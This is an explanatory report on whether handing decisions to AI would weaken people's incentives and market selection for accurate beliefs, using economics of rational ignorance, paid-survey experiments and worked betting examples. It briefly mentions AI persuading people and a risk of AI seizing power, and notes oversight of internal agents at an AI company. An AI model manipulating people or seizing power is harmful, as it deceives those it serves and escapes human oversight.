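# Reduced human epistemic effort under AI delegation

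## What the concern says and the terms it uses

Reduced human epistemic effort under AI delegation is the possibility that people will take less care over what they believe if artificial intelligence (AI) makes their decisions for them. An investor who misjudges an economy usually loses money. The prospect of loss gives the investor a reason to find out what is true, and when that reason is too weak, the loss moves money to people who judged better. If an AI system makes the trades well, the investor can be wrong about the economy for years and stay rich. Some researchers worry that people in this position would become less careful but keep their wealth and offices, so their errors would continue to shape public life.

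"Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". *Epistemic effort* is the time and care a person spends finding out what is true, for example by reading a company's accounts before buying its shares. *Epistemic practices* are the habits and norms by which people and groups form, check and correct beliefs. A good one for an investment fund is to have analysts write down their forecasts and to score those forecasts a year later. *Delegation* means letting an AI system make a decision, or following its advice without checking it, as when an investor approves forty AI recommendations in a morning without looking into the reasons. Reading an AI's recommendation and looking into the reasons before deciding does not count as delegation.

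### Finnveden's two statements

*Project ideas* (Finnveden, 2024), published in January 2024 on the website of the research group Forethought, lists projects that could help humanity reach correct beliefs as AI improves. It describes three ways AI could make people's beliefs less accurate. First, AI could become much better than humans at persuasion. Second, people could ask AI assistants to shield them from views they now find reprehensible, and so lose the chance to change their minds. This is a case of *lock-in*, the fixing of a belief so that later evidence or argument cannot change it. The third, which is the concern of this report, is "reduced incentives and selection for good epistemic practices". Finnveden argues that the ability of people and groups to gain influence has so far depended partly on having accurate beliefs. Once AI is capable enough for humans to hand over all decision-making,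 their beliefs and practices could get much worse without any loss of influence.

The phrase "incentives and selection" covers two mechanisms. Under the *incentive effect*, people take more care over their beliefs because errors would harm them. Under the *selection effect*, people or groups with less accurate beliefs lose influence, whether or not anyone changes their mind. An investor who loses money on a bad bond and studies the next one more closely shows the incentive effect. If the investor learns nothing and the clients move their savings to a rival who had studied the bond, the selection effect has put more money in the hands of someone with accurate beliefs, even though nobody's beliefs have improved. The incentive effect requires people to foresee the harm, while the selection effect can occur without foresight if there are rivals and enough time.

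Finnveden wrote that it was unclear how important such incentives and selection had been in the past, but that he found it "hard to rule out" that they had been important. He concedes in a footnote that the fit between influence and accuracy has been far from perfect, since religions posit many false beliefs and have still spread, in some cases giving the groups that adopted them a competitive advantage. This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because if a false creed can strengthen a group, then competition favours useful beliefs, and true ones only where truth is useful. Truth and usefulness mostly coincide for beliefs about bonds, but they need not for beliefs about the afterlife. Finnveden also pointed readers to earlier discussion between the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Wei Dai. Christiano (2021), in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*,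 had already described competition as a sanity check on human deliberation that it would be scary to lose.

Finnveden raised the concern again in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024), alongside a possible benefit. AI could make it cheaper to delegate the work of finding things out, because software costs nothing to copy. If developers learn to train AI systems that reliably seek the truth, delegating would also become easier, because users would have less reason to fear deception. More delegation could therefore spread epistemic abilities more equally, but it could also weaken the incentives and selection for reasonable human beliefs, "because AIs make all decisions that matter for your power". The worry takes up only a few lines in each piece, and Finnveden gave far more space to ways AI could improve what people know.

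### The argument step by step

Those few lines contain five linked claims. First, people who make errors lose power, so people take care and careless groups lose ground. Second, AI takes over the decisions. Third, errors then no longer lead to a loss of power. Fourth, care and good practices decline. Fifth, society's beliefs suffer as a result. Each claim could be false for a different reason, so it helps to follow one example through all five. The example is an investor who runs a fund and wrongly believes that a certain government will never default on its debt.

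The first claim is that, before delegation, the consequences of being wrong push people to check the evidence. Suppose a fund manager buys a government's bonds, the government defaults, and her clients leave. Next time she reads the budget figures, or she loses her clients to a rival who does. The claim fails for beliefs whose errors do the holder little harm. The manager may be just as wrong about the causes of crime without any effect on her fund. The claim also fails when error benefits the holder, as when clients prefer a confident manager to an accurate one. The concern depends heavily on this claim, because delegation can only remove a pressure that already existed.

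The second claim, that AI takes over the decisions, is hard to check from outside. In Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart*, Angelo Calvello imagines a $2 billion hedge fund with three AI agents on its staff chart. One drafts trade ideas, another monitors risk against limits, and the third reconciles positions and drafts client reports. Each answers to a human. The fund has delegated little if those humans examine the agents' work and nearly everything if they approve it without checking, but the chart is the same in both cases. AI might also stay too unreliable for some decisions, clients and lawmakers might insist on a human, or people might choose to keep making a decision themselves. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, argues for one such choice in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Because researchers are still unsure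 how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, he holds that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Such a rule would give the overseers a reason to understand what they oversee, but it would do little for everyone else.

Suppose the investor lets an AI make her trades. It sells the bonds before the government defaults, and the fund grows. She dismisses the default as a freak event and keeps her false belief, which no longer loses her money as long as she leaves the AI alone. If she orders it to keep the bonds, she takes the loss, because even a capable AI will carry out a foolish instruction. She also has to choose which AI to trust, and where systems differ in quality, poor judgement about them would still lose her money. Her beliefs can also affect how other people treat her. A commenter on Christiano's post observed that much human thinking and speech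 serves to signal intelligence, loyalty or wealth. Such signals win allies and careers, so clients might leave a manager who talks nonsense, even if her AI invests well. But a show of loyalty can reward a false belief as readily as a true one. Finnveden's version avoids most of these complications because it describes the limiting case, in which AI makes every decision that matters. Short of that limit, false beliefs would still harm the people who hold them, but less than they do now.

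The decline in care comes next. The investor who used to spend Sunday evenings on budget reports now does something else. Economists have modelled a version of this step. According to MIT's summary of work by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, AI that gives people recommendations fitted to their situation discourages them from learning. But people also inquire out of curiosity or professional pride, and the incentive effect applies only to effort motivated by the prospect of gain or loss. The loss of selection works differently. It removes a force that used to weed out bad beliefs, but doesn't itself push beliefs in any direction. Beliefs get worse only if new errors arise, for example through wishful thinking, and have time to accumulate. A person can drop a habit of checking within months, but the effects of missing selection would probably take much longer to show.

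The last claim is about harm to everyone else. Our investor still has her fortune, advises the finance minister and owns part of a newspaper. Her view that governments do not default now reaches both without first costing her any of the money that makes people listen to her. The whole argument leads up to this harm, but it is also most open to attack here, because less effort need not mean less accuracy. If her assistant correctly and convincingly explains over breakfast why the government is about to default, she may end up better informed than she was after all those Sundays. Finnveden took this possibility seriously in *Project ideas*. He expected AI to make thorough investigations so easy that they could produce overwhelming evidence on questions that now divide people, and he thought people might come to trust an AI's honesty more than they can usually trust one another's.

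Human beliefs could also come to matter less. In an article on how AI could change the way people work out what to believe, Forethought expects outcomes to depend more and more on how well AI systems themselves reason. That would reduce the harm but not remove it, since people who keep their power would still tell the AI what goals to pursue. Finnveden feared that a bad enough state of knowledge might not correct itself, because people would have lost the judgement needed to switch to better methods. He thought the danger was greatest in ethics and other parts of philosophy, where there are few objective standards for detecting mistakes. In the August piece, he wrote that his probability of AI seizing power would fall by more than half if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. This is one person's subjective estimate, and it covers bad beliefs from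 any cause, not only weaker incentives.

### Persuasion and loss of skill

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "epistemic risks" for threats from AI to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep a healthy information environment. The incentive and selection concern is one of these risks and is easy to confuse with two others.

AI persuasion is a separate concern. If a bank uses a chatbot to talk an investor into buying its bonds, the bank is trying to change her mind, and a regulator can take action against it. The loss of incentives requires no persuader and no lie. The investor could stop caring whether governments default even if every AI system in her office were honest. The two dangers would compound each other, since a person with no reason to check a claim is easier to persuade of it.

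The other is loss of skill through disuse. Forethought calls this "epistemic dependence": people who hand more and more of their thinking to AI may lose the ability to think critically for themselves. An essay from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, warns that wide use of generative AI could erode human expertise in that trade. A reader's comment under the Forethought article separates the two ideas by treating a good outcome as roughly the product of whether people try to understand and whether they can. A missing incentive makes people try less, while disuse makes them less able. After ten years of delegation, our investor may have forgotten how to read a national budget, or she may remember how and not bother. Offering her money for a correct forecast would help to tell which. If her accuracy recovers at once, she had lacked a reason to try. If it stays low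 however much she tries, she has lost the skill, and restoring the incentive would help little until she relearned it.

### How far delegation has gone by late 2026

The best-documented case of large-scale delegation is the development of AI itself. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on its own operations in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August and collaborated with humans on more than 90%. It found no part of the measured work in which Claude was fully autonomous. Yang Chen (2026), in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, explains that "leads" means the AI does most of the work while a human gives high-level instructions and supervises, and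 reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February.

Supervision of this kind can still amount to delegation. Anthropic ran about 30,000 AI agents at a time on its main internal platform in August, and Reuters reports that they made more than a billion decisions that month. The company screens each action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. People couldn't read a billion decisions in a month, so they must be accepting most of them unexamined.

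The agents' work involves some judgement as well as labour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at hard moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which examined Anthropic's research from the inside. METR also found evidence of AI's contribution. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Readers cannot retrace much of that reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of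 the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Delegation is growing outside the AI companies too, at least among programmers. According to an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

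All these figures describe software and AI research, where many mistakes show up within minutes because the program fails to run. The concern depends on decisions by investors and ministers, and the figures do not measure how often they follow AI advice without checking it. Even at Anthropic, people still set the direction of the work, so Finnveden's limiting case, in which AI makes every decision that matters for a person's power, remains some way off.

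## What accurate beliefs pay the person who holds them

Delegation can weaken the incentive effect only where people now have something to lose by being wrong, and how much they have to lose varies enormously between beliefs. A driver who misjudges a bend finds out within a second, but a voter who misjudges a trade policy may never find out, and would have lived under the same policy however she voted. The *private cost of error* is what a person loses by holding a false belief, not counting what others lose. AI that makes people's decisions for them would lower this cost for many beliefs at once. Elections are a well-studied example of how people behave when it is already close to zero.

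### Rational ignorance

The economist Anthony Downs explained this behaviour in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). In a passage that the blogger DBx (2017) reproduces, Downs observes that one vote is "lost in a sea of other votes", so a voter gets the same government whether or not she has studied the candidates. She benefits if other voters are well informed, even if she is not, and she cannot make up for it alone if they are badly informed. She therefore leaves the studying to others, who have the same reason not to do it. Suppose a better government would be worth $10,000 to her and she has one chance in ten million of casting the deciding vote. Even a perfectly informed vote is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, too little to justify an evening reading party manifestos. Economists call this *rational ignorance*: people stay uninformed because getting the information would take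 more time and effort than it is worth to them.

The argument also seems to imply that a voter whose ballot changes nothing has no reason to vote. Somin (2006), in *Knowledge about Ignorance*, replies that voting can be worth the trouble even when becoming well informed is not. Voting takes an hour or so, while following economic policy takes years. Somin adds that rationally ignorant people also make poor use of the information they do have.

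Other critics doubt that most voters have any view about their chance of deciding an election. If they have none, they cannot have calculated that studying the issues is a waste of time. But people can end up ignorant without calculating anything. A voter suffers no consequences from her own mistaken opinions about tariffs, so nothing prompts her to reconsider them. The difference between choosing not to study and drifting into carelessness matters for AI because the drift would probably be slow. A fund manager who has read budget reports for twenty years might keep reading them out of habit long after her AI had taken over the trades.

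The Hastings Center's *Motivated Ignorance* argues that if ignorance is a response to incentives, giving people more information will not fix it. AI may therefore not keep people well informed even if it makes good answers easy to get, because people still have to want the answers enough to ask.

### Rational irrationality

In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2001) observed that people hold political and religious beliefs with great certainty and err systematically in one direction. Ignorance alone should leave them unsure, with errors in every direction. Caplan argues that people enjoy some false beliefs and indulge in them when doing so does them little harm, which he calls *rational irrationality*.

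In his lecture notes, Caplan treats irrationality as a good that people buy. Its price is the material success they give up by keeping a mistaken belief, so one can draw a person's demand curve for irrationality on any given issue. In an extract on the History News Network, Caplan compares irrationality to pears, which people also buy less of as the price rises. People who buy irrationality get comfort, security and a sense of identity, and they avoid careful thinking, which is often hard and discouraging.

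Suppose the fund manager is a patriot who trusts her own government never to default. While she picks the bonds herself, that belief could cost her a lot of money, so she has good reason to entertain doubts. If an AI picks them, the belief costs her almost nothing, and she can be as certain as she likes. Caplan's model predicts the direction of this change but not its size. If she never much enjoyed the belief, she won't hold it more firmly just because it puts less money at risk.

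Caplan also models irrationality as a "normal good", the economic term for something people buy more of as they get richer. If AI made people richer and reduced the harm they suffer from their own errors, the model would predict more irrationality for both reasons. He does not consider all irrationality wasteful, since a false belief that harms nobody else may be worth its drawbacks to the person who enjoys it. Problems arise when an error harms the person who makes it much less than it harms society, as in elections, where the voter enjoys the belief and everyone lives under the policy. Delegation would create the same imbalance for anyone who keeps influence over others while an AI looks after their own interests.

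The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *The marketplace of rationalizations* that people can only believe things for which they can find a justification, even when being wrong would not harm them. When many people want to hold similar beliefs, others compete to supply the justifications in exchange for money or status. Our fund manager would need a respectable-sounding reason why her country is different, and patriotic newspapers would probably supply one.

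### Beliefs as clothes

Caplan lists other people's reactions as an indirect reason for wanting false beliefs. Williams thinks they are the main reason. In *Socially adaptive belief*, he defends the hypothesis that people form some beliefs based on unconscious expectations of how others will respond, and that others often reward ungrounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. He describes two kinds in Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022). People lean towards beliefs that they gain from spreading, such as a high opinion of their own talents or group, and towards beliefs that display their qualities and loyalties. One difficulty came up in Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*. Nobody can see a belief, so someone could be rewarded for saying the right thing while privately believing something else.

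*Are Beliefs Like Clothes?*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, compares beliefs with clothes, which keep people warm and also show others who they are. People dress mainly for warmth in harsh weather and mainly for show in mild weather. Beliefs similarly guide a person's actions and make an impression on others, and Hanson argues that most people find it hard to say one thing and think another. He expects accuracy to matter more where errors carry strong personal penalties and few people are watching, as in military missions and engineering projects. He expects the impression on others to matter more for beliefs about large elections and about abstract questions in philosophy, religion and science.

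Hanson remarks that bikinis might be in fashion in the Arctic if people could wear a parka undetected underneath. AI could similarly protect people from the consequences of inaccurate beliefs. The fund manager's AI would act on an accurate assessment of the bonds, so she would be free to hold whatever opinion looked best. Hanson thought that people could reduce the conflict between the two roles of belief by delegating actions to well-designed institutions, such as political parties or academic journals, in which social pressure favours accuracy. On his account, delegation can produce accurate decisions without making the delegator's own beliefs more accurate.

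In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan (2013) found that the subjects who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking were the most likely to process information in a way that suited their politics. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, describes "identity-protective cognition", the tendency to accept or dismiss evidence according to what one's group believes. He reports that on topics that provoke it, the people best at avoiding misconceptions about science are also the most polarised. On this view, skilled reasoners use their skill to serve whatever goal they have, so those who want to please a group and lose nothing by being wrong will use it to defend the group's position.

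### When study stops paying

A simple rule shows how delegation acts on these rewards. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a published model. The *delegated share*, d, is the fraction of a person's consequential decisions that AI makes, from 0 to 1. Studying a question pays if

(1 − d) × gain in accuracy × stakes > cost of study

Suppose the fund manager would lose $100,000 by making the wrong decisions about government debt. Studying national budgets would lower her risk of error by 5 percentage points, and the time it takes is worth $1,000 to her. If she makes every decision herself, studying is worth 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000, five times the value of her time. If AI makes half the decisions, studying is worth $2,500. If AI makes 80% of them (d = 0.8), studying is worth $1,000, the same as her time. If AI makes more than that, she would do better to spend the time on something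 else.

The same arithmetic applies to her patriotic belief. Suppose it adds 10 percentage points to her risk of error but earns her goodwill from friends and clients worth $500. The belief's expected cost is then (1 − d) × 0.10 × $100,000, which is $10,000 with no delegation. At d = 0.95 the cost falls to $500, the value of the goodwill, and at higher levels of delegation she gains money overall by holding the belief.

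| Delegated share (d) | What study is worth to her (it costs $1,000) | What the false belief costs her (it earns $500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.5 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| 0.8 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 0.95 | $250 | $500 |
| 0.99 | $50 | $100 |

When d is between 0.8 and 0.95, she is like Downs's voter, with no reason to study but also no reason to embrace a falsehood. Above 0.95 she is like Caplan's voter, who does have a reason to embrace one. The order of these thresholds depends on the figures. If the goodwill were worth $3,000, the false belief would pay from d = 0.7, when study was still worth its cost.

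Study stops paying when d reaches 1 − cost ÷ (gain in accuracy × stakes), so AI can also raise this threshold by making study cheaper. If a good AI tutor cut the manager's cost from $1,000 to $100, study would pay until d reached 0.98. A person could then delegate nearly everything and still have a weak financial reason to be well informed.

The rule's simplifications mostly exaggerate the effect. It assumes that her beliefs do not affect the AI's decisions, but an owner who can overrule her AI can still lose money by acting on a mistaken belief. It also assumes that the decisions she keeps are no more important than the ones she hands over. If AI makes nine-tenths of her decisions but the remaining tenth involves half the money, delegation halves her incentive rather than cutting it by nine-tenths, as the rule implies. The rule also treats study as all or nothing, while economists who model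 learning under AI advice let people adjust their effort by degrees.

### Do higher stakes improve beliefs?

All of this assumes that people with more to lose form more accurate beliefs. Researchers have tested this assumption by paying people for correct answers.

In American surveys, supporters of the two main parties often disagree about plain facts. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, give an example from 1988, when unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% since 1980 under a Republican president. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had fallen, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked whether such gaps reflect different beliefs or a desire to praise one party and criticise the other. They ran one experiment in a large 2008 election survey and another in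 2012 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone answered factual questions, and some people earned money for correct answers. Payment reduced the gap between the parties by slightly more than half. In the second experiment, some people could also earn money by admitting they did not know, and the gap shrank further.

Caplan welcomed these results in a blog post, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, and wrote that the size of the effects surprised even him. He pointed out that real elections resemble the condition without payment, because nobody pays voters for being right about matters such as the deficit.

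Prior and colleagues surveyed national samples of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey had five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. A randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers erred in their party's favour and 28.1% erred the other way. The researchers used the difference, 11.5 percentage points, as their measure of bias. Payment cut the bias to 6.1 points. It had a smaller effect on accuracy, raising the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5%.

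The respondents can't have learned much about the economy in the meantime, because Prior and colleagues gave them only about a minute per question to stop them looking up the answers. Payment must have changed what they did with the knowledge they already had. Some presumably reported an unwelcome fact they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and others guessed more carefully. Prior and colleagues call this "motivated responding" and distinguish it from dismissing unwelcome evidence, which leaves a person with a false belief. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because many people have no settled belief to report. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, notes wide agreement among political scientists that people make up many survey answers on the spot.

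These experiments therefore show only that a dollar or two makes people more honest, or at least more careful, about what they already half know. They do not show that people with something to lose find out more, which the incentive effect requires. In Prior and colleagues' unpaid group, people who knew more about politics gave more biased answers about the economy, but this pattern disappeared when people had an incentive to be accurate. Some of the bias among Kahan's clever partisans may therefore be for show, and they may be able to drop it when it costs them money.

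If delegation mainly led people to profess beliefs they privately doubted, the damage would be easier to undo. The fund manager might give a patriotic view of the government's finances when a minister asked over dinner, but she would still have her doubts and could act on them if she ever took back control of the bonds.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues studied reasoning with much larger sums in *Cognitive Biases* (2023). They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where their budget allowed a bonus of about $130, more than the median participant's monthly income. Other students could earn a hundredth of that. In the first part of the experiment, everyone also answered questions with no bonus.

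In one task, students estimated how likely a woman was to have breast cancer if she tested positive on a screening test. One woman in a hundred has the disease. The test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, but so do 95 of the 990 healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or about 8%. Most people guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. Other tasks tested whether an irrelevant number would sway the students' estimates, whether they could pick out the evidence that would disprove a rule, and whether they could resist an obvious but wrong answer.

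Students who could win the large bonus spent about 40% longer on the questions than those who could win the small one, but they hardly did better. Only the questions with an intuitive but wrong answer showed a statistically clear improvement, from 38% correct to about 48%. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. An extra minute of thought was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics to predict the results, and the average prediction was that the large bonus would improve performance by 25%.

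This evidence weakens the concern. If people who try harder are no more accurate, they lose little accuracy by trying less, and an AI that gets the answer right is a clear improvement. In the rule above, the gain from study would be close to zero. But the students sat alone at a computer for at most 100 minutes and had to rely on what they already knew. A hospital making the same calculation can hire a statistician. High stakes probably improve decisions largely by leading people to gather data, take time and find someone who knows the method, and neither the survey experiments nor the Nairobi study let people seek information they didn't already have. Hiring a statistician is also a kind of delegation, so some of the accuracy people have shown in important matters came from others.

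### Whose incentives would change

One objection is that most people already have no incentive to form accurate beliefs about most public questions, so delegating to AI can't remove one. If an informed vote is worth a tenth of a cent to a voter, she loses at most that much incentive when an AI tells her how to vote. Caplan and Hanson would extend the point to religion and philosophy. The objection is largely right, and it creates a problem for Finnveden's view that the danger is greatest in ethics and other parts of philosophy. Errors in those subjects have rarely cost anyone much money, so delegation has little incentive to remove. If human beliefs about ethics get worse under AI, lost incentives probably won't be the cause.

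Delegating work to AI could still indirectly leave voters less informed. A shopkeeper who sets her own prices has to notice inflation, and a farmer who decides what to plant learns about the weather and trade. They learn these things for private reasons, then use the knowledge when they vote, with no extra effort. If AI sets the prices and chooses the crops, they lose those reasons to learn and vote without that knowledge. The paid-answer experiments don't show how much voters' knowledge depends on their work, because they tested recall of national statistics.

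The largest change would come for people who now suffer serious consequences from their own errors in decisions that AI could take over. Investors are the clearest case because a wrong belief about a company directly costs them money and shifts wealth to people who judged better. Executives' salaries and jobs depend on reading their markets correctly, although they can often blame a bad year on the economy. Military commanders fit Hanson's description of harsh weather because one who is wrong about the enemy's position can lose his soldiers, his command and his life. If an AI planned the operations well, the commander could keep his rank with a much poorer understanding of the war.

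Public officials face the consequences of only some of their errors. A finance official who misjudges the risk of a debt crisis may lose her post if the crisis comes next year, but if it comes after she has retired, the public bears the loss. She already stands to lose much less from such an error than society does, and delegation would widen that gap. These judgements rest on incentives, not on studies of how such people behave.

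People with more at stake may keep studying even when they delegate more. For a wealthy investor with $1 million at stake and the other figures unchanged, study pays until the delegated share, d, reaches 0.98. For a small saver with $20,000 at stake, study only just pays before any delegation, so the saver would stop after delegating even a small share. This comparison assumes that both face the same $1,000 cost, but understanding a multinational company or a military campaign takes far more work than understanding a savings account. If the cost rises in proportion to the stakes, both stop at the same value of d.

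### Motives that survive delegation

People also look into things because they are curious, take pride in being right, or feel they ought to. Prior and colleagues' 2008 survey gives some evidence of how strong these motives are. Another third of the respondents earned nothing for correct answers but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. The message reduced bias about as much as paying people $2 per answer did. Bias was 3.4 points among people who read the message, 3.8 points among those who were paid, and 9.9 points among those who got neither.

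The appeal made people's answers fairer but hardly more accurate, with the share of correct answers moving only from 33.2% to 33.5%. People made fewer errors that flattered their party and more that reflected badly on it, as if they had noticed their own bias and overcorrected. When the researchers mentioned President Bush in the questions, both the appeal and the money seemed to lose about half their effect, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. The survey also took only minutes, whereas someone who hands decisions to AI would need to stay motivated for years.

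Curiosity might last that long, and delegation could even help by freeing time for it. But curious people study what interests them. The fund manager might stop reading budget reports and become an expert on Byzantine coins, which would be of little use to the minister who asks for her advice on debt.

Reputation is a stronger motive for people in public life, and it can favour truth as well as error. Williams argues that if social rewards shape how people think, a community can change its norms to reward better reasoning. This works only if others can tell who reasons well. At present, a fund's results are some evidence, though not much, of its manager's judgement. Once an AI makes the trades, the results reflect the AI's judgement, and clients have to assess the manager's judgement from how she talks.

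## How markets shift wealth towards accurate beliefs

An investor can lose her money to people who make better bets, even if she has no motive to improve. Economists have discussed this selection effect since 1950 and proved that it works under certain conditions. The same mathematics shows how much the effect slows when AI places some of the bets.

### From Alchian's race to a theorem

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms survive by making profits, whether through good reasoning or luck. Three years later Milton Friedman compared this process to natural selection and concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profits. In the 1960s Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied the argument to investors, as Blume and Easley recount in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Cootner reasoned that traders who consistently forecast share prices better than average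 would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would have a growing influence on the price.

Alchian compared competition to a race, in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". People get ahead by being better informed than their rivals, which may not require them to be well informed. If AI led all fund managers to neglect the economy equally, none would lose clients to the others, so selection would not stop the decline.

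Decades later, Sandroni (2000) proved in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that among equally patient people, those who make inaccurate predictions lose their wealth to those who make accurate ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a wide class of economies with complete markets, in which people can bet for or against every possible outcome. People must be equally patient because someone who saves more can end up richer than someone who predicts better. At least one trader must also have or learn accurate beliefs, since markets can only favour beliefs that somebody holds. Under these conditions, people's attitudes to risk don't affect who keeps their wealth in the long run.

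The theorems hold because people give up wealth in outcomes they think unlikely in exchange for more wealth in outcomes they expect. Over many rounds, the person who judged the odds correctly holds the most wealth in the outcomes that happen.

### The cost of a false belief

*Relative entropy* measures how far a person's probabilities are from the true ones. For each possible outcome, divide the true probability, q, by the probability the person believes, b, and take the natural logarithm. Then multiply by q, and add up the results for all outcomes:

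relative entropy = sum of q × ln(q ÷ b)

Relative entropy is zero if the person has every probability right and positive otherwise. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, explain how it affects wealth. An investor who wants her wealth to grow fastest should divide it between bets in proportion to her beliefs, putting 30% on an outcome that she thinks has a 30% chance. If she does this every round, her relative entropy is how far her log wealth falls behind, on average per round, that of someone who knows the true odds.

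This example uses their formula with invented figures. An event has a probability of 0.6 in every round, and two traders start with $100 each. The accurate trader believes the probability is 0.6, so he stakes $60 on the event happening and $40 on it not happening. The overconfident trader believes it is 0.8, so she stakes $80 and $20. They then split the $200 in proportion to what each staked on the actual outcome. If the event happens, she gets $114 and he gets $86. If it doesn't, she gets $67 and he gets $133. She wins more often than she loses, but her losses are larger than her gains.

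Her relative entropy is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.105, so his wealth grows by about 11% a round relative to hers. If the event happens in 30 of 50 rounds, the expected number, he ends up 187 times as rich as she is. She has only about a 5% chance of being ahead after 50 rounds.

This shift in wealth also corrects the price. Blume and Easley, in *The Market Organism* (2006), show that the price of a bet in a market like this one is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. A bet that pays $1 if the event happens costs 70 cents in the first round, when the two traders are equally rich. After 50 rounds it costs about 60 cents, which is the correct price. Neither trader has changed their beliefs, but the one who was wrong has almost no money left to influence the price.

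### When AI places the bets

Now suppose an AI that knows the true odds places a share d of the overconfident trader's bets. She resets the split every round so the AI always handles the same share of her wealth. At d = 0.5, the AI bets half her money using the true probability of 0.6, and she bets the other half using her own estimate of 0.8, so her combined bets are the same as if she believed the probability were 0.7.

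| Delegated share (d) | Probability implied by her bets | Her average loss per round (log wealth) | His lead after 50 rounds, if the event happens 30 times | Her chance of being ahead after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.105 | 187 to 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.023 | 3.1 to 1 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.0034 | 1.19 to 1 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.0008 | 1.04 to 1 | 45% |

Her loss shrinks roughly with the square of (1 − d). At d = 0.9 she still makes a tenth of her bets on a false belief, but she loses less than a hundredth of what she lost before. This is because she misplaces a tenth as much money and, with her combined bet close to the true odds, loses about a tenth as much on each misplaced dollar. Easley and colleagues find the same pattern for small errors in markets with any number of outcomes. A trader with a fixed error eventually loses nearly everything to a rival who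 has learned the true odds, but this takes about four times as long if the error is half as large.

The squared relationship holds only if the AI and the trader share every bet. If the AI instead placed all her money in nine rounds out of ten and she placed it all in the tenth, she would lose about 0.0105 a round, a tenth of the original loss. People who delegate some decisions entirely and keep others entirely would therefore stay under more pressure than the table suggests. Resetting the split, however, adds to her losses. If she never topped up her own pot from the AI's, her pot would shrink, but the AI's would keep pace with the accurate trader's wealth. At d = 0.5 she could then never have less than half his wealth.

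At d = 0.9, with the split reset, the accurate trader needs about 820 rounds on average to become twice as rich as the other trader, compared with seven rounds at d = 0. If each round were a yearly decision about a country's debt, 820 rounds would take about eight centuries. If the traders traded many times a second, they could take minutes. Selection would therefore last longest for beliefs that traders test very often, and people would probably hand these beliefs to AI first.

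As delegation (d) rises, other differences between traders start to matter more than accuracy. One is patience. In this kind of model, a more patient trader spends less of her wealth each round and reinvests more. If the accurate trader reinvests 85% of his wealth, the overconfident trader has to reinvest over 94% to keep up with him when she makes all her own bets (d = 0), but only 85.1% at d = 0.9. A head start also lasts longer with more delegation. If she inherits ten times his starting wealth, he catches up after about 22 rounds on average at d = 0, and after about 2,700 at d = 0.9.

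Delegation does make the market price more accurate. At d = 0.9, the first-round price is already 61 cents. Delegation also spares her from ruin, a benefit that economists have begun to take into account. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank financial markets, including those that restrict borrowing or trading, when people hold different beliefs. But with delegation she keeps about half of all the wealth while still believing 0.8, so holders of the false belief have about as much wealth as holders of the accurate one.

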